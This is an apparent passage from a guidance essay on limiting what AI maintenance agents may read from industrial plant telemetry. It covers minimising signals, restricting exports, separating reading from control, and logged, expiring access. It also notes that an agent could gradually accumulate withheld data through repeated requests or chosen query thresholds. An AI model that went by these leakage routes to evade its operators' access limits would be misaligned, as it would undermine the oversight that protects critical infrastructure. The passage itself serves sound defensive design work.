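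A plant should avoid combining telemetry with information that fills known gaps in it, such as data sheets or the records of similar plants. By default, an agent that reads telemetry should not also have the engineering drawings, and an agent that looks after one site should not read data from its sister sites. These limits will make the agent worse at explaining faults, but an engineer can consult the drawings when it reports one.

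### What the agent may keep and pass on

These limits fail if the agent can freely pass on what it has learned. Restricting the size of its messages would not help much, because a model of a system's dynamics can be very small. Derner and colleagues' agent described the pressure in a fermenter with about six fitted numbers, which would fit on one line of a maintenance report. Restricting the form of the messages would be safer. UK NCSC (2026), in guidance on connecting OT to other networks, recommends checks that admit only data with an expected structure and expected values. An operator could apply similar checks to an agent's reports, allowing them to state only the pump, the suspected fault and its urgency. Longer explanations could go only to the maintenance engineer.

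An agent's notes, saved code and fitted models may still describe the plant's behaviour after the operator has deleted the readings, so a deletion rule has to cover them too. If a vendor runs the agent, the contract should say whether the vendor may train models on the data. CISA recommends settling this in a data usage policy, tracking which data leaves each system and under whose identity, and inspecting AI systems' prompts and outputs. Clinton recommends sending an agent's traffic through a proxy that allows only approved destinations and that the agent cannot reconfigure.

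A message to another agent is also an export, so the operator should consider both agents' permissions together. After Anthropic's incident-response agent asked a second agent for a fix, Clinton judged that the worst outcome would have been a code change containing a line from the production logs. The risk would be greater if the first agent had read a year of a plant's telemetry and the second could operate the plant's pumps.

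Records of how an organisation monitors and tests the agent itself need separate treatment.

### Whether a broad reader may act

An agent that reads widely should not also control equipment. Otherwise a single fault or theft of credentials would supply both the data and the control that a well-informed attack requires. The UK NCSC's 2026 guidance advises that monitoring and analytics systems should have no direct control over OT. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for fixing the problems it reveals, with extra approval for high-impact actions. If a second agent adjusts the pumps, it should see only the data it needs to do so, and the agent that reads widely should not be able to give it orders.

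An agent with read-only access can still affect the system by recommending changes to people. CISA suggests sending these recommendations through the organisation's existing process for approving changes. The engineers who review them should ask whether each proposed change is a repair or an experiment. An experiment such as varying a setpoint for an hour would produce the kind of data that the limits on reading had removed. The engineers might still approve it, for instance to confirm a fault, but they should treat it as a request for more read access.

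### A pump-maintenance agent

Suppose a pumping station with three pumps records 400 signals every second. A vendor offers an agent that warns of worn bearings weeks ahead, and the simplest installation would send it everything:

400 × 86,400 = 34,560,000 values a day.

The task needs only the vibration level, bearing temperature, motor current and outlet pressure of each pump. That makes 12 signals, and one-minute averages are enough:

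12 × 1,440 = 17,280 values a day.

The agent therefore receives one two-thousandth as much data. Dropping signals cuts the data by a factor of about 33, and averaging cuts it by a factor of 60.

The amount of data is only a rough guide to what the agent can learn. The smaller feed supplies about 6.3 million values in a year, and the full feed would supply as many in less than four and a half hours. If the station ran steadily during those hours, the agent would probably learn more from the year of averages, because they would reflect changes in demand, maintenance stops and power cuts.

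Some of the most revealing items that the operator withholds are also very small.

| Withheld item | Approximate size | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| High and low alarm limits for every signal | 800 numbers, or two seconds of the full feed | Where operators believe danger begins |
| One pump's start-up, second by second | 240 values for four signals over a minute | How fast the pump and pipes respond |
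| Commands and setpoint changes | Perhaps a few hundred entries a day | Which responses follow which actions |
| Controller settings | Perhaps a few dozen numbers | Help in separating the plant's behaviour from the controller's |
| Permitted dry-running time, from the pump's manual | One number | A damaging condition absent from normal records |

An operator who made the 2,000-fold cut but included the manuals and alarm limits might reveal more about the system than one who released all 400 signals, unlabelled, from an hour of steady overnight operation.

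The 12 signals also carry risks. Manufacturers publish curves that relate a pump's pressure, flow and power, so an agent with the right curve could estimate the withheld flow from the pressure and motor current. It would also learn when demand for water peaks. The operator has to accept these risks or give up the early warning.

The narrow feed also has drawbacks. A pressure surge that lasts a second would almost vanish in a one-minute average, so the station's own alarms must keep using exact readings. A blocked inlet can make a pump vibrate, as a faulty bearing can. Without inlet pressure readings, the agent might blame the bearing, and the maintenance team would replace a good one.

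The operator can reduce these drawbacks by temporarily giving the agent more detailed data. When the agent suspects a fault, it could request an hour of second-by-second data on four signals from that pump, which is 14,400 values, fewer than it normally receives in a day. If the pattern does not look like bearing wear, an engineer could add the inlet pressure. Somebody should count these requests, since an agent that made them every day would gradually assemble the detailed record that the operator had withheld.

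Before installation, the operator could run the agent on reduced data from the weeks before past bearing failures and see how early it would have warned. This test won't show much if the station has only two such failures on record. The operator should still begin with the narrow feed, because signals can be added later but data already sent out cannot be recalled.

### Four ways to enforce the limits

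The most familiar method is to set a permission for each signal. The historian would let the agent read the 12 signals from the three pumps and refuse requests for the other 388. This enforces the choice of signals better than instructions in the agent's prompt, which Microsoft warns against relying on. But a permission normally doesn't limit how often or for how long the agent reads a signal, or which other signals it reads alongside it. Somebody also has to maintain the list, and each later request to add one more signal will look reasonable.

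A service that answers only set questions can be much stricter. The agent might ask whether a pump's vibration has risen by more than a tenth since last month at the same load, and receive only "yes" or "no" instead of the raw data. But if the agent could choose the threshold freely, it could use ten such answers to narrow a reading to about a thousandth of its possible range. The operator should therefore fix the thresholds and limit how often the agent may ask. However, the agent cannot discover a fault that nobody wrote a question for, and spotting unexpected patterns may be the main reason to use an AI agent.

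Another design copies data out of the plant through a one-way gateway. The UK NCSC recommends copying the historian to a buffer network between the plant and the office, where office systems can request data after proving their identity. A data diode can ensure that nothing travels back. But the guidance notes that a diode guarantees only that data flows one way, and the copy may still contain everything in the original. The copy also creates a second place from which the data can be stolen. An operator can reduce this problem by filtering the data before it leaves the plant. CISA prefers designs that send out only the "required features or summaries".

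Logged, expiring access limits how long an agent can read and leaves evidence of what it read. Access has to expire automatically because, as Microsoft points out, temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. CISA wants an AI system to appear in the logs under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. ASD's ACSC recommends alerts when somebody views or removes OT data, including planted files that set off an alarm when touched. These measures don't catch an agent that learns more than the operator expected from data it is allowed to read, because logs record what the agent received, not what it inferred. Expiry also has little effect when the process is fast. De Sá and colleagues' observer, for example, needed only two seconds of a motor's start-up.

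These methods work better together. At the pumping station, software inside the plant could calculate the 12 averages and send them through a one-way gateway to a copy that holds nothing else. The agent would read the copy under its own identity, with permission that expired unless an engineer renewed it. Requests for extra detail would go through a separate service. An intruder who took over the agent would still get the averages and any models the agent had built.

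### What existing rules require

The strictest rules considered here apply to electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, which take effect in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of these standards, CIP-011-3, requires companies to have a documented programme to protect information about the grid's important computer systems. A FERC letter, *Approval of Reliability Standards CIP-004-7 and CIP-011-3*, describes the protected information as anything about those systems that someone could use to gain unauthorised access or that could pose a security threat. Mejia (2026) lists this requirement among the areas of focus for 2026 in *CIP-011-3 R1*, a presentation for the body that oversees compliance in Texas.

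FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order issued in March, approved a successor standard, CIP-011-4.1, and a revised definition of the protected information. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 26 May as the order's effective date. The new versions become mandatory in 2028, though companies may adopt them earlier. FERC approved them to let grid companies run several virtual computers on one physical machine, not to regulate AI agents.

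A companion standard, CIP-012-2, concerns live telemetry more directly. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance. PJM (2026), a grid operator in the eastern United States, quotes the standard as requiring companies to reduce the risks of unauthorised disclosure, unauthorised modification and loss of availability of real-time monitoring data. Disclosure therefore counts as a risk even if nobody alters the data.

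But CIP-012-2 protects data only while it travels between control centres. Once the data has arrived, an authorised agent can read all of it without causing an unauthorised disclosure. The wording of the information-protection standard also makes it unclear whether a long record of a turbine's behaviour is covered, since it may not count as information about a computer system. A grid company could plausibly satisfy both requirements and still give its maintenance agent far more data than the agent needs.

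The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is widely used but is not a regulation. Its third revision (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) predates most of the agents discussed here. NIST began work on a fourth in January 2026. In its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), NIST proposes new or expanded guidance on AI and machine learning in OT and asks the public what to include, but the document contains no rule on what an AI system may read.

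The voluntary December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners comes closest to addressing the question. For a predictive-maintenance system with read-only access, it recommends logging all inputs and outputs, controlling what leaves the network and testing the system with simulated attacks. It also advises operators to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. However, it does not say how operators should choose which signals the system may read, at what resolution and how far back. It emphasises intellectual property and patterns of activity as reasons to protect measurements.

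ASD's ACSC takes the danger of an adversary's knowledge more seriously. It compares an adversary who gains in-depth knowledge of an OT system to one already positioned inside a company's office network, and suggests responding to both in a similar way. An operator who accepted that comparison would have to limit what an AI agent may read in ways that none of these documents yet specifies.

### The case for letting agents read widely

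Many operators don't monitor their own plants well enough. Dragos found adequate monitoring of OT networks in only 46 per cent of its assessments. It notes that evidence of what happened during an incident disappears once commands have been sent, unless somebody records it. It also found that 82 per cent of organisations lack clear criteria for when an odd event in the plant should trigger a security investigation. An agent that reads everything might recognise such events for them.

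Good visibility also seems to limit damage. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) calls it essential to capture event logs, engineering files, network data and process data to catch intruders before they do damage. On this view, an operator who restricts what a maintenance agent can read because of what it might infer gives up a large, proven benefit to avoid a harm that nobody has measured.

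The benefit is real, although Lee's figures probably overstate it. Organisations that pay for comprehensive monitoring are likely to also have better backups and more security staff, and Lee's company sells monitoring. More importantly, an organisation can record data widely without letting every agent read it. The station can store all 400 signals and let its intrusion-detection team search them, while the maintenance agent gets only 12 averages.

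Broad access is much easier to justify for an agent that detects intrusions or unexpected faults, because nobody can say in advance which signals will matter. The agent should run inside the plant's network if possible, with no control over equipment and no outside connection except a restricted channel for alerts. It may need to monitor commands as well as readings, so that it can detect when a controller receives an order that no operator gave.

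Restrictions can keep a useful agent from seeing data it needs, as happened with the blocked inlet. Temporary access solves part of this problem, but only if the agent realises that it needs more data. During an incident, the operator may reasonably open almost everything for a few days, because failing to find the cause could be worse than what the agent might learn. Engineers starting up a new plant may need similar access for some weeks. In each case the operator should set an end date at the start and decide what happens to the agent's notes and models.

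Write controls already stop direct harm, and an operator with time to fix only one thing should fix those first. Dragos found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81 per cent of its assessments, which is a more urgent problem than how finely an agent can read a vibration signal. But a future attacker may not face the write controls that stop the agent today, so limits on reading are still worth adding where they add little burden, such as when a task needs only 12 of 400 signals.

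A harder objection to answer is that much of the knowledge is available elsewhere. ASD's ACSC observes that adversaries often do not need to enter protected OT systems to get all the data they need. It asks operators whether vendors, technicians and consultants hold copies, and whether engineers have left files in email, on laptops or in the cloud. If a plant's drawings and controller settings are in a dozen inboxes, restricting one agent will achieve little until somebody removes those copies.

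Telemetry still contains information that documents lack. It shows how a particular pump behaves after nine years of wear, with its own pipes and load, while a manual describes only a new pump of that model. Someone who has the documents can also learn more from the telemetry, so wide circulation of the drawings is sometimes a reason to protect the telemetry more carefully. The objection holds where the equipment is standard, site-specific differences are small, and anyone can buy the same machine and test it.

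Broad read access is also easy to justify where better knowledge of the system would hardly increase the possible harm. One example is a small pump with a mechanical relief valve and a spare on the shelf. Another is a plant that anyone with write access could ruin with a single command, where the money is better spent on preventing that command. The case for narrow access is strongest at a plant whose safety systems stop crude interference but might miss slow, well-informed interference, especially if its equipment takes months to replace. The UK NCSC warns that attackers with deep knowledge of a system may deliberately target such equipment to prolong the disruption.
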